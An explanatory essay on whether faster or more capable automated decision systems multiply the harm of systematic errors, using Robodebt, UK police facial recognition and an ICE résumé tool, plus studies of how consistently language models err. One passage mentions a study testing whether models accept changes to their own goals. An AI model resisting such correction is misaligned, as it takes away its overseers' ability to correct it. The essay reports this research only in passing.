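# Whether Faster AI Decision-Making Amplifies the Harm of Systematic Biases

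## What speed, capability and systematic error mean, and what is in dispute

Governments, employers, banks and hospitals use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, and some of these systems make the same mistake in every similar case. In autumn 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to identify recruits with police experience, who needed only four weeks of online training instead of eight weeks at an academy. According to two unnamed officials in The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, the tool put everyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" into the shorter course, including people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers.

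The officials did not know how many recruits had missed the longer training, though they said field offices give new officers some further instruction before sending them out. ICE rechecked the résumés by hand and began recalling people to the academy. A clerk could have made the same mistake, but would have read fewer résumés, and another clerk might well have read them differently. Does making decisions faster, or with a more capable system, multiply the harm of such an error? Is depending on AI in a critical setting risky in itself? Both questions use terms that people often confuse, so the definitions come first.

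### Systematic error, random error and unfair treatment

A systematic error, or bias in the statistical sense, goes in the same direction whenever similar cases come up. A random error, or noise, varies from one decision to the next on the same or similar cases. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two by whether they balance out on average over many cases. Random errors do, though they may distort any one result, and systematic errors do not.

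Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit. All of them are entitled to it, and 50 of them are self-employed. Two officials each review all the applications, and each wrongly refuses 50, an error rate of 5%. The first official makes random mistakes, through tiredness or misreading a figure. The second does not know how to count irregular income, and refuses all 50 self-employed applicants and nobody else. If the people who were refused apply again to the same official, the first will refuse about 5% of the 50, two or three people, and after a third attempt almost nobody will be left without the benefit. The second will refuse the same 50 people every time. This second official would make no mistakes on a test that included only salaried applicants.

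If the pile grows to 10,000 applications with the same mix, each official makes 500 wrong refusals, so volume multiplies random errors as well. The two kinds of error differ in how they can be corrected. A second try or a second opinion corrects most random errors, but not a systematic error shared by whoever decides the case again. However, once somebody has found out what the second official is doing, a single instruction can correct all the cases, while errors caused by tiredness can't be corrected that way.

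The self-employed in this example have suffered a systematic error, but not necessarily discrimination in the legal sense. Schwartz and colleagues explain that US courts recognise two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages people with such a characteristic much more than others. Unfair treatment of a group is thus one kind of systematic error, and an overall error rate can hide it completely.

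One such case is the software British police forces use to compare a suspect's picture with stored custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, tested its accuracy and whether it performed equally across groups. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the false match rate at a lower setting was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. At those rates, 10,000 searches per group for people who are not in the database would produce 4 false matches for white subjects and 550 for Black subjects.

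### Four aspects of speed

Speed covers several things too. Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, a philosophical analysis of automated decisions, separates four of them.

Duration is the time one decision takes. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, instantly turns the answers to a long written survey into a score, whereas a person would have to read them. Timing is when a decision is made relative to the conduct it judges. A bank's fraud software stops a suspicious payment before it goes through, while an investigator would look into it afterwards. Frequency is how often a person is judged. Credit bureaus once updated a borrower's score roughly every month, and Susser reports that they now adjust it constantly. More frequent checks only make an ankle monitor more precise, but they change what a credit score is. The score used to summarize months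 of conduct. Now it changes with each lapse, and the borrower has less time to make up for one.

Lived time is how the people affected experience all this, and Susser admits that he is speculating about it. He mentions two friends who talked in a bar about going back to Japan and saw advertisements for cheap flights to Tokyo the next day. There is little evidence that phones listen in, but the timing disturbs people. More seriously, people need time to understand a decision before they can contest it.

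Making each decision faster is different from making more decisions. Shorter decisions make room for more of them, but throughput, the number of decisions made per unit of time, can change independently of how long each one takes. An official who spends half an hour on each file gets through 16 in a working day. Software that takes one second per file is 1,800 times faster, but if it receives the same 16 files, the same systematic error would produce no more wrong decisions per day than the official's would. If an agency instead runs a hundred slow programs side by side, no single decision is faster, but the error affects a hundred times as many people. The number of wrong decisions therefore depends on throughput. Faster decisions can also cause harm when they leave no time for anyone to intervene, as when a filter blocks a message in a split second, before anyone else sees it.

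Deciding quickly can also produce a systematic error that a slower process would avoid. Susser's main example is the moderation of online posts. One post reads as a death threat, but later posts reveal that the writer was shouting at a friend who had lured him to a surprise party. The information that would settle the matter does not exist when the first post goes up, so a filter that decides at once will tend to err in one direction, against speech whose context arrives late. Consistent with this, Facebook's fast default process removed a good deal of permitted content, and the company added a slower review by better-trained staff for politicians and celebrities.

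Waiting for context can do harm, since some threats are real, and between friends the context may never appear in writing. Susser says he is not arguing against speed as such. The US Constitution promises defendants a speedy trial, even if that means leaving out some relevant information. Whether a fast decision is suitable depends on whether the relevant facts already exist when the system decides. They do for a speeding ticket, but a teacher's effect on students builds over months or years, so an early evaluation will miss most of it.

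Susser reports an older argument by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain about "perfect enforcement", in which software makes it impossible to break a rule. Copy protection for digital music and films is an example. But people often draft rules poorly, and programmers translate them into code imperfectly. Near-perfect enforcement amplifies these mistakes because a bad rule then hurts everyone it covers, rather than only some of them. It can also lock the mistakes in, perhaps because blocking conduct in advance leaves no offence, no accused and no hearing at which somebody might object that the rule is wrong.

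Zittrain also worried that full enforcement would remove a restraint on governments, which is the difficulty of enforcing every law. It would also override the supposed victims of a breach, who sometimes prefer to let it pass, like copyright owners who enjoy the free promotion. His argument was about fixed rules, but it also holds for an AI model to the extent that the model applies one learned pattern to everybody. A learned pattern creates a further problem because it is harder to read than a written rule.

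### Capability

Capability is the difficulty and variety of the tasks a system can do well. It is separate from speed. Better hardware can make the same model answer faster without making it more capable, and a more capable system may be slower because it works through more steps before answering. Improving one can even reduce the other. Computer scientists whom Susser quotes see "an inherent tension" between how correct a computation is and how long it takes.

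Speed determines how many cases a system can process in a given time. Capability affects what share of those cases it gets wrong, which ones it gets wrong, and how much work people are willing to give it. Suppose an agency replaces a system that errs in 1% of a million cases with one that errs in 0.1%. Wrong decisions fall from 10,000 to 1,000. If that improvement leads the agency to give the new system ten million cases, wrong decisions return to 10,000. Even a highly capable system cannot use information that does not exist yet, such as a post that nobody has written.

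### Human oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people approve, monitor, override or stop an automated system. In its closest form, a person approves each case before it takes effect, so the process runs no faster than that person. Under monitoring, decisions take effect automatically while someone watches and steps in if one looks wrong. People can also review totals afterwards, such as the refusal rate for each type of applicant. Closer oversight is not always better. Someone who approved the second official's decisions one at a time would see a series of plausible refusals, and would need to look at the totals to notice that every self-employed applicant had failed.

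Automation bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments, is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong. For example, a reviewer might sign off on the advice with a payslip that contradicts it on the desk. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that is usually right, as when a reviewer signs off without opening the file.

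A systematic error lasts for the sum of two delays. Detection delay is the time from the first wrong decision until someone establishes that the system errs systematically. Correction delay is the time from then until the wrong decisions stop. Much of the disagreement about speed is about how long these delays last.

### Three positions

One position is that speed multiplies harm because systems make errors faster than people can correct them. NIST warns on its *AI Research* page that AI systems can increase the speed and scale of harmful biases, and Schwartz and colleagues add that the damage can spread as organisations extend a model across fields and industries. Software decides faster than people do, but complaints, audits and court cases take as long as before. Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme is a well-known example, though it used a simple rule rather than AI. Susser adds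 that organisations often spend the time they save on initial decisions handling appeals, where that time is harder to see. According to an account he cites, the contract for Indiana's automated welfare system measured how quickly call centres responded but not whether their decisions were right.

Correction can be slow even for one person with a plain case. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports on a disabled woman in Michigan who lost out on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, in 2025. She was eligible, but the state's benefits system, which was ordinary software rather than AI, made an error. Although she is a former bank manager who describes herself as good with technology, it took months of pushing before the state reversed the decision. The case shows that the delay can lie with the agency, and replacing the software with AI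 would not by itself shorten such a delay. One case cannot show how common these delays are.

The opposing position is that speed is neutral or even helpful, because automated errors are consistent, visible and quick to fix. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019), a New York Times column, compares two studies of racial discrimination. In one, researchers sent employers similar résumés under the names Jamal and Brendan. They found bias on average but could not show that any one firm was at fault, and training people out of their biases has modest effects at best. In the other, Mullainathan and his co-workers found bias in a health care algorithm, and both they and the manufacturer soon had prototypes that would remove it.

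Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan likewise argue that algorithms make it far easier to tell whether discrimination has occurred. An examiner can run the same application twice with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a manager's past judgment. On this view high throughput even helps, because a pattern that would take years to appear in an official's decisions appears in an algorithm's within days. Algorithms also have to be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, who have biases of their own.

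The police face search supports half of this. The laboratory could measure the bias precisely, and the Home Office says it has since bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. But a bias that is technically easy to remove can stay in place because users like the results. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had successfully pressed to keep using a system with a known bias after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it heard of the problem only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

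A third view is that the effect of speed depends on whether errors can be detected and reversed and whether decisions are reviewed. Kleinberg and his co-authors partly share this view, since they expect algorithms to promote equity only "with the right safeguards in place". A mild example comes from Massachusetts, where an AI system mis-scored about 1,400 of 750,000 school essays, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores did not fit the essays, including one essay that had received zero out of seven and deserved a six. The state resolved the problem in early August.

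The machine had marked the essays quickly, but its errors did little lasting harm because the scores were still preliminary and schools had a fixed period in which to query them. Finding the fault also took some luck, because it involved one or two students in each affected district. People were already re-marking 10% of the essays as a check, but the investigation started because a teacher had doubts about three essays.

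The third position is the easiest to agree with, but no one can apply it to a particular system without specifying the conditions. To do that, an assessor first estimates the harm a systematic error would do at the planned throughput, given realistic delays, then determines what kinds of errors the system makes, whether other systems share them, and whether the human reviewers catch them. The organisation can then set how long review takes and which decisions wait for it, and plan how to detect, stop and correct the errors that get through. Finally, it decides how far to depend on the system and which people, skills and procedures to keep as a fallback in case the system fails or someone switches it off.

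## Estimating how much harm a systematic error does at a given speed

To estimate the harm, an assessor needs the number of cases the system decides each day, the share of them that the systematic error gets wrong, the harm one wrong decision does, and the time the error lasts. Some wrong decisions do little damage because staff reverse them early, so that part comes off at the end:

harm = throughput × share of cases wrongly decided × harm per case × (detection delay + correction delay) − harm reversed in time

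This is a way of tallying harm, not a published or tested model. The unit can be money, days without income or the number of people. For the Massachusetts essay scores, the last term cancelled almost all of the rest of the sum.

The quantities also affect one another. A faster system has a higher throughput, but it may reveal an error sooner, overwhelm the people who handle appeals, or get different cases wrong.

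### Three ways harm can respond to speed

Suppose a benefits office has applicants from two groups of equal size, and a systematic error makes it wrongly refuse one group 5 percentage points more often than the other. At 20 decisions a day, ten applicants come from the disadvantaged group, and the error causes one extra wrongful refusal every two days on average. At 1,000 decisions a day, it causes 25 every day.

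If the office learns of the error only through complaints, a court ruling or outcomes that take months to appear, the time to detection doesn't depend on how many cases the office decides. Harm then grows in proportion to speed. If detection takes 90 days, the slow office harms 45 people in that time and the fast one harms 2,250.

The office could instead compare the two refusal rates itself, using a test that needs 3,120 cases to tell a gap of this size from chance. The slow office takes 156 days to collect them and the fast one just over three. By then each has decided 1,560 cases from the disadvantaged group and wrongly refused 78 people, so speed makes no difference to the harm. People who expect automated bias to show up quickly assume a check like this, but it only works if somebody runs the test from the first day and knows which group each applicant belongs to.

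Many systems combine the two. A test reveals the gap, and then lawyers have to agree on what went wrong, programmers have to change the system and managers have to approve the change. If that takes 90 days, the totals look like this:

| Stage | 20 decisions a day | 1,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting 3,120 cases | 78 people | 78 people |
| 90 days until the error stops | 45 people | 2,250 people |
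| Total | 123 people | 2,328 people |

The error deprives one applicant in 40 of the benefit, so at T decisions a day the total number harmed is (3,120 + 90T) ÷ 40, where 3,120 is the number of cases needed for the test and 90T is the number decided in 90 days. Raising the speed fiftyfold, from 20 to 1,000 decisions a day, multiplies the harm by about 19. The two terms are equal at about 35 decisions a day. Above that speed, the decisions made during the 90 days account for most of the harm, and in a very fast system the cases needed for the test add little to the total.

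Stopping the error quickly therefore spares far more people in the fast office. Cutting the delay after the test result from 90 days to nine would spare about 40 people in the slow office and 2,025 in the fast one. Even then, the fast office would harm 303 people. To do no more harm than the slow office does when it takes 90 days, the fast office would have to stop the error less than two days after the test result.

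These are totals, and the risk to each applicant is the same in both offices. The fast office also gives correct decisions to many more people. If 1,000 people apply every day regardless of how fast the office works, the slow office leaves most of them in a queue, so the comparison should include the harm of waiting.

Harm can also grow faster than speed when the capacity to review or appeal decisions is fixed. Suppose everyone affected by the error appeals at once, and the appeals staff can correct ten cases a day. At 400 decisions a day, the error produces ten wrong refusals, and the staff keep up. At 500 a day, it produces 12.5, so the backlog grows by 2.5 people a day and reaches 225 after 90 days. At 1,000 a day, the backlog grows by 15 people a day and reaches 1,350 over the same period, so doubling the speed multiplies the unrepaired harm by six. In practice, the staff would fall behind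 at lower speeds, because people who were rightly refused also appeal.

### What the formula leaves out

The harm in each case usually depends on how long the error goes uncorrected. A family that loses its income for a week may borrow from relatives, but after three months it may have lost its home. Even if each person's harm grows by the same amount every day until the office restores everyone's benefit, the total grows with the square of the delay. At 25 wrong refusals a day, a 90-day delay leaves 2,250 people without the benefit for an average of 45 days each, or 101,250 days in total. A 180-day delay leaves 4,500 people without it for an average of 90 days each, or 405,000 days in total. Debts and evictions make the total harm grow even faster.

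Some harms, such as the loss of a home or a life, cannot be undone by a refund or any other later correction, so an assessor should list them separately.

The formula also makes it easy to overlook that the share of wrong decisions can change greatly as throughput rises, as it did in Robodebt, Australia's rule-based welfare-debt scheme.

### How Robodebt gained its speed

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the federal benefits service, and their entitlement for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it. For years the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared these reports with the pay that employers had reported to the tax office. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) examined what happened when the department automated much of the follow-up. Glenn was the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman,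 who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

The comparison found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff investigated only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk, because the department lacked the resources to check the rest by hand. For the financial year 2016–17 it planned about 783,000 interventions, 39 times the number staff had been investigating each year, partly by going back over discrepancies it had stored since 2010–11.

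The actual pace was lower. *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019), a follow-up by a later Ombudsman, counted 225,588 cases opened between July 2016 and April 2017. That is a yearly rate of about 270,000, or 13 to 14 times the manual volume.

Under the manual process, a compliance officer asked the recipient for payslips. If those did not arrive or did not settle the matter, the officer usually wrote to the employer, using the department's legal power to demand payroll records, and entered the actual earnings for each fortnight. The guidelines allowed income averaging, which means spreading the tax office's total evenly over the period, only when every other method had failed.

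A simplified example shows how averaging income can create a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above A$100. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then has no shifts for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$500 in each. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, she would be entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, or A$5,850 in total, although she reported all her income and owes nothing.

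Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight. It can also favour the recipient. Someone who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next is due A$450 and then A$500, but averaging allows A$500 both times. The direction of the error depends on the pattern of work, so the error is systematic, and it affects people with irregular earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students are particularly exposed to it because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

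One of Glenn's cases closely resembles the casual worker's. A woman he calls Ms H left her job in November 2010, moved and claimed unemployment benefit, telling Centrelink that she had stopped work. The tax record listed her with the same employer for the whole year, so the system assigned some of her wages to months when she had earned none and raised a debt of A$5,874.53. She sent in bank statements and her employment contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked all year. She then received a letter saying, by mistake, that she didn't need to do anything more. About a week later, a debt collector demanded immediate payment. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

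When recipients did not supply figures for each fortnight, the automated scheme no longer asked employers and instead averaged by default. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Ombudsman's office, writing in July 2017 in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, called this decision "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to obtain payroll data. The system could send about 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of cases staff had once investigated in a year. The department gained this speed by leaving the slow part of the job, finding out what people had earned, to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from six years earlier.

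The default then applied in most cases. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that about 60% of recipients in a 2015 pilot did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Glenn adds that half of those who did respond accepted the tax office's figures. At those rates, tax data would settle about 80% of cases. Accepting the figures was an easy mistake to make. A security guard with irregular shifts confirmed his annual total online because it was correct, and received a debt of A$3,777.43 that the department later cancelled.

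So the error changed along with the speed. Averaging had been rare before the scheme, and officials had usually applied it with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that earnings were steady. The department also had a warning in 2014, when its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Averaging therefore rarely gave the same answer as the process it was about to replace, though the differences could be small and could go either way, so the figure isn't the share of people who were overcharged.

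Higher volume also changed the mix of cases. Staff had handled the 20,000 riskiest files each year. From July 2015 the department released the next 100,000 to officers who were already averaging by hand, and from July 2016 it moved on to the rest. In the pilot, 76.8% of cases in the targeted risk categories ended in a debt, compared with 69.6% overall. Glenn expected the full rollout to include more discrepancies that did not lead to a debt. When an agency works through its riskiest cases first, each further batch usually contains more people who have done nothing wrong.

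Both effects can occur with an AI system. An agency may gain speed by letting a model infer a fact that staff used to check, or by extending the model to cases that staff never had time to open. In either situation, the old process's error rate is a poor guide to the new one's, so the assessor needs a new estimate based on the cases and evidence that the new system will use.

### The dispute over the 20% figure

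By early 2017, critics said Robodebt had a 20% error rate, because about a fifth of the people who received a first letter turned out to have no debt. Glenn objected that the letter asked people to explain a discrepancy, which he thought was a reasonable request. The share who explained it successfully was also about the same as under the manual process, when it ranged from 17.23% in 2007–08 to 25.5% in 2009–10.

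The one-fifth figure was not an error rate, but an unchanged percentage still affects many more people when volume rises. If a fifth of cases involve people who have to account for themselves but owe nothing, that is 4,000 people a year at 20,000 cases and more than 156,000 at 783,000. Manthorpe found that in the first ten months, 38,760 assessments ended without a debt.

The 20% figure also left out the people averaging was most likely to hurt. Someone who never saw the letter, or who could not find old payslips, counted among the 80% with a debt, whether or not the debt was real. Glenn asked the department how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it replied that it had not modelled this. He recommended that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had not responded. Even so, he concluded that the debts were accurate on the information the department had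 when it made each decision.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found instead that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. Glenn had asked whether the system calculated correctly from the data it had, while the commission asked whether those data could show what a person had earned in a given fortnight. Glenn also had incomplete information. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the commission found that two government departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office and avoid effective scrutiny.

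Later figures on corrected debts have a similar weakness. Manthorpe reported that the share of debts the department later reduced or cancelled fell from 16% before May 2017 to 8% in the following 16 months. He credited better selection of cases and a more gradual rollout. But a debt usually shrank only if the recipient provided new information, and from February 2018 the department was working through people who had not answered its first letter or had not finished the process. The drop may therefore partly reflect fewer people contesting their debts.

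### The final count

The official totals come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment approving the settlement of a class action. The government had used averaging to unlawfully assert debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 per person. It had recovered about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them, or about A$2,000 per person. The class action had about 648,000 members, but the settlement gave no money to around 202,000 of them, whose debts rested largely on payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied.

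Some of the 433,000 people whose debts were unlawful may still have received more than they were due, and the government argued in court that some had. The A$1.763 billion is therefore the amount claimed without a legal basis. Averaging probably overcharged people by less than that, but the overcharge can't be calculated from these totals.

The scheme ran for about 53 months, from July 2015 until November 2019. At the old pace of 20,000 investigations a year, officials would have opened about 88,000 cases. Even if they had averaged in every case, they would have wronged at most about a fifth as many people as the scheme did, so volume alone accounts for a factor of roughly five. The rest of the harm came from the decision to average by default, since officials using the old process would have averaged in only a small part of those cases.

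Detecting the error arguably took no time, given the department's 2014 analysis and a government lawyer's advice that year that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. The public detected it later, and high volume may have hastened this. Officers had averaged by hand for a year from July 2015, and at least one of them raised concerns internally, but the public outcry began only after the fully automated rollout of September 2016 and was loud by December. Approaches to the Ombudsman about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. Confusing letters, which left out the helpline number, also contributed to this.

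Correction did not speed up in the same way. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. The scheme continued for almost three more years, about two-thirds of its life. Murphy reports that by 30 May 2017 a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaging as a basis for debts in about 29 cases. The government neither followed those decisions nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question. According to Manthorpe's figures, the department raised another 211,347 debts between May 2017 and August 2018, more than the 139,613 it raised in the first ten months, though some of the later debts were based on payslips.

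The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case. Most of the harm therefore fits the calendar situation, in which the number of people affected grows with the number of days that pass and the number of cases the system can handle per day. The delay arose because ministers and senior officials wanted the savings, and had little to do with technology. A slower system under the same management might have lasted just as long but reached fewer people.

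Capacity also ran short, though the department could expand it. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary and agency staff to deal with enquiries, which reduced the savings that had justified the scheme.

Refunds began in July 2020, up to five years after the first debts. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment summary, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), records that the government had returned A$707.9 million by the time the parties settled in November 2020. The government agreed to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs. The court's scheme divided the payment according to how much the government had taken from each person and how long it had kept the money. *Largest class action settlement in Australian history poised for approval* (Robbie, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another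 A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

Very little of this counts as harm reversed in time. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* quotes the commission as noting that people had taken out loans, used credit cards or drawn down their retirement savings to pay. The commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government raised alleged debts against them. One mother told the Federal Court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money she said he did not owe.

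## Finding out whether a system's errors are systematic, and what greater capability changes

The estimates so far assumed that somebody already knew the error was systematic. An assessor looking at a new system usually has only an error rate, and a rate of 5% fits both the tired official and the one who could not count irregular income. Three tests help to tell such systems apart:

1. Submit the same case many times, and count how often the answer is wrong and whether it is the same wrong answer.
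2. Submit variants of the case, with different names, amounts or wording but the same reasoning behind the right answer, and see whether they go wrong too.
3. Submit pairs of cases that differ in one attribute, such as the applicant's sex, and compare the results.

Repeating a case can mislead an assessor who runs no other tests. Developers can switch off most of the randomness in a language model's answers, and the model will then repeat even an accidental mistake every time it gets the same file. Testing variants of the case shows whether the mistake extends to similar cases. The assessor also needs to know the right answers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of AI analysis of customer comments, warns that "repeatability can preserve a systematic error".

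### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide a system's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its individual answers scatter around that average.

As an example, a model might answer a four-option question 30 times, picking A, the right option, 18 times and B 12 times. Four numbers represent each answer, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from the right one, which is 0 for A and 2 for B. The average error over the 30 answers is 0.8.

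The average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the right answer is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which is the bias squared. The total error is 0.8, so the remaining 0.48 is variance. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error, here 0.48 ÷ 0.8, or 60%.

| Answers in 30 tries | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 18, B 12 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
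| A 3, B 27 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A 3, B 9, C 9, D 9 | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |

The last two models are wrong equally often, but one of them nearly always gives the same wrong answer. The same formula gives an error-incoherence of 95% for the tired official, who wrongly refuses any given applicant 5% of the time, and 0% for the official who always refuses the self-employed.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

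Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this method to find out whether AI models fail consistently or erratically. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its own goals. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used ten different sets of worked examples, one set per prompt, and took three answers with each.

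The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more random, though about equally accurate. Even this difference may reflect the questions more than the models. As *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out, a short chain of reasoning can probably make fewer options look plausible than a long one can.

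To study the effect of model size, the researchers gave general-knowledge questions to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They ranked the questions' difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share of errors stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy.

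In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM criticized how the paper presented its results on size, arguing that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3, another family of open models, the random share fell with size in four of five groups of questions. RobertM also objected that a ratio doesn't measure how many errors a model makes, so a nearly perfect model can score as highly incoherent, while a broken one that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. A reply from the paper's side accepted some of these points, agreed that the writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another response, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the random share lumps together failures with different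 causes and remedies.

The dispute is mostly about hard tasks and the behaviour of future, far more capable systems. Fast routine decisions, such as checking a payslip against a form, are mostly easy tasks, and on those the critics and the paper agree. If the pattern carries over, a more capable model will make fewer errors in routine work, but a larger share of them will be systematic. This is an inference, because the experiments did not include decisions on benefit claims, and Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025 on models that are now several generations old.

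Suppose an older model gets 500 of 10,000 routine cases wrong and would repeat 250 of those errors on a second try. A newer model gets 100 wrong and would repeat 90. The newer model makes fewer systematic errors, but a second try would correct the decision for only one in ten of the people affected by its errors, compared with half for the older model.

Running a model more times does not remove its systematic errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. A majority vote can even turn a random error into a systematic one. If a model gets a yes-or-no case wrong in 60% of runs, a single run gives the applicant a 40% chance of the right answer, but the majority of 101 runs will be wrong about 98% of the time.

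### Evidence from newer models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, many of them about pictures. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but when they had to succeed on four tries at all four variants, they did so for only 85.8% of the groups on average. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

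Their figures allow a rough check of the inference about capability. After one wrong answer, three more tries at the same question would also fail about 95% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate model, and 52% of the time for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least accurate. These two models fit the inference, but the other 16 all fall between 56% and 71% with no clear trend, so the support is weak. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, and ordinary office work may contain fewer such questions.

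Many of these repeated errors were narrow. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its variants. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any error had errors on just one question, and the model solved the other three every time. An assessor who only repeated the same question would have called such an error systematic, even though the model answered similar questions correctly.

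Other errors have a recognisable direction. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six models follow paths through images and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 41.7% to 74.3% of cases, depending on the model, which would almost never happen if the models were guessing at random.

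*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to routine administrative work. It tested seven models on questions that loan officers ask about bank statements, such as which deposits count as large, using two different sets of documents for each question and answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to make a mistake on the second set after a mistake on the first as after a correct answer. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of the errors come from false beliefs in the models.

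The ratio alone doesn't support that claim, because some questions are harder than others. If a model guessed on a fifth of the questions and got half of those wrong, and made random errors on 2% of the rest, the ratio would be nearly 6 without any false belief. Better evidence comes from the 36 wrong answers by Gemini that they read. Several rested on fixed misconceptions, such as that every wire transfer is international. A lender using this model would repeatedly misjudge domestic wire transfers.

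Kelly and colleagues also measured what happens when a model reasons less, which is a common way to make it faster. When Gemini 4 Carbon ran at low instead of high effort, the share of mathematical and rule-following groups it solved every time fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On visual tasks, the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Gemini 4 Neon had no measurable overall loss at low effort. Assessors therefore have to test a system at the speed setting it will use, since results from a slower setting may not hold.

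### Testing pairs that differ in one attribute

A paired test can find unequal treatment even when nobody knows the right decision, because two applicants with the same record should get the same result. Toles and colleagues showed seven models bank transfers that differed only in the sender's name and asked which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of transfers from English names and 74.0% of those from non-English names. Four flagged every Arabic, Hindi and Chinese name. Writing these names in the Latin alphabet lowered the rate across all seven models from 92.4% to 52.9%, so the script accounted for part of the effect.

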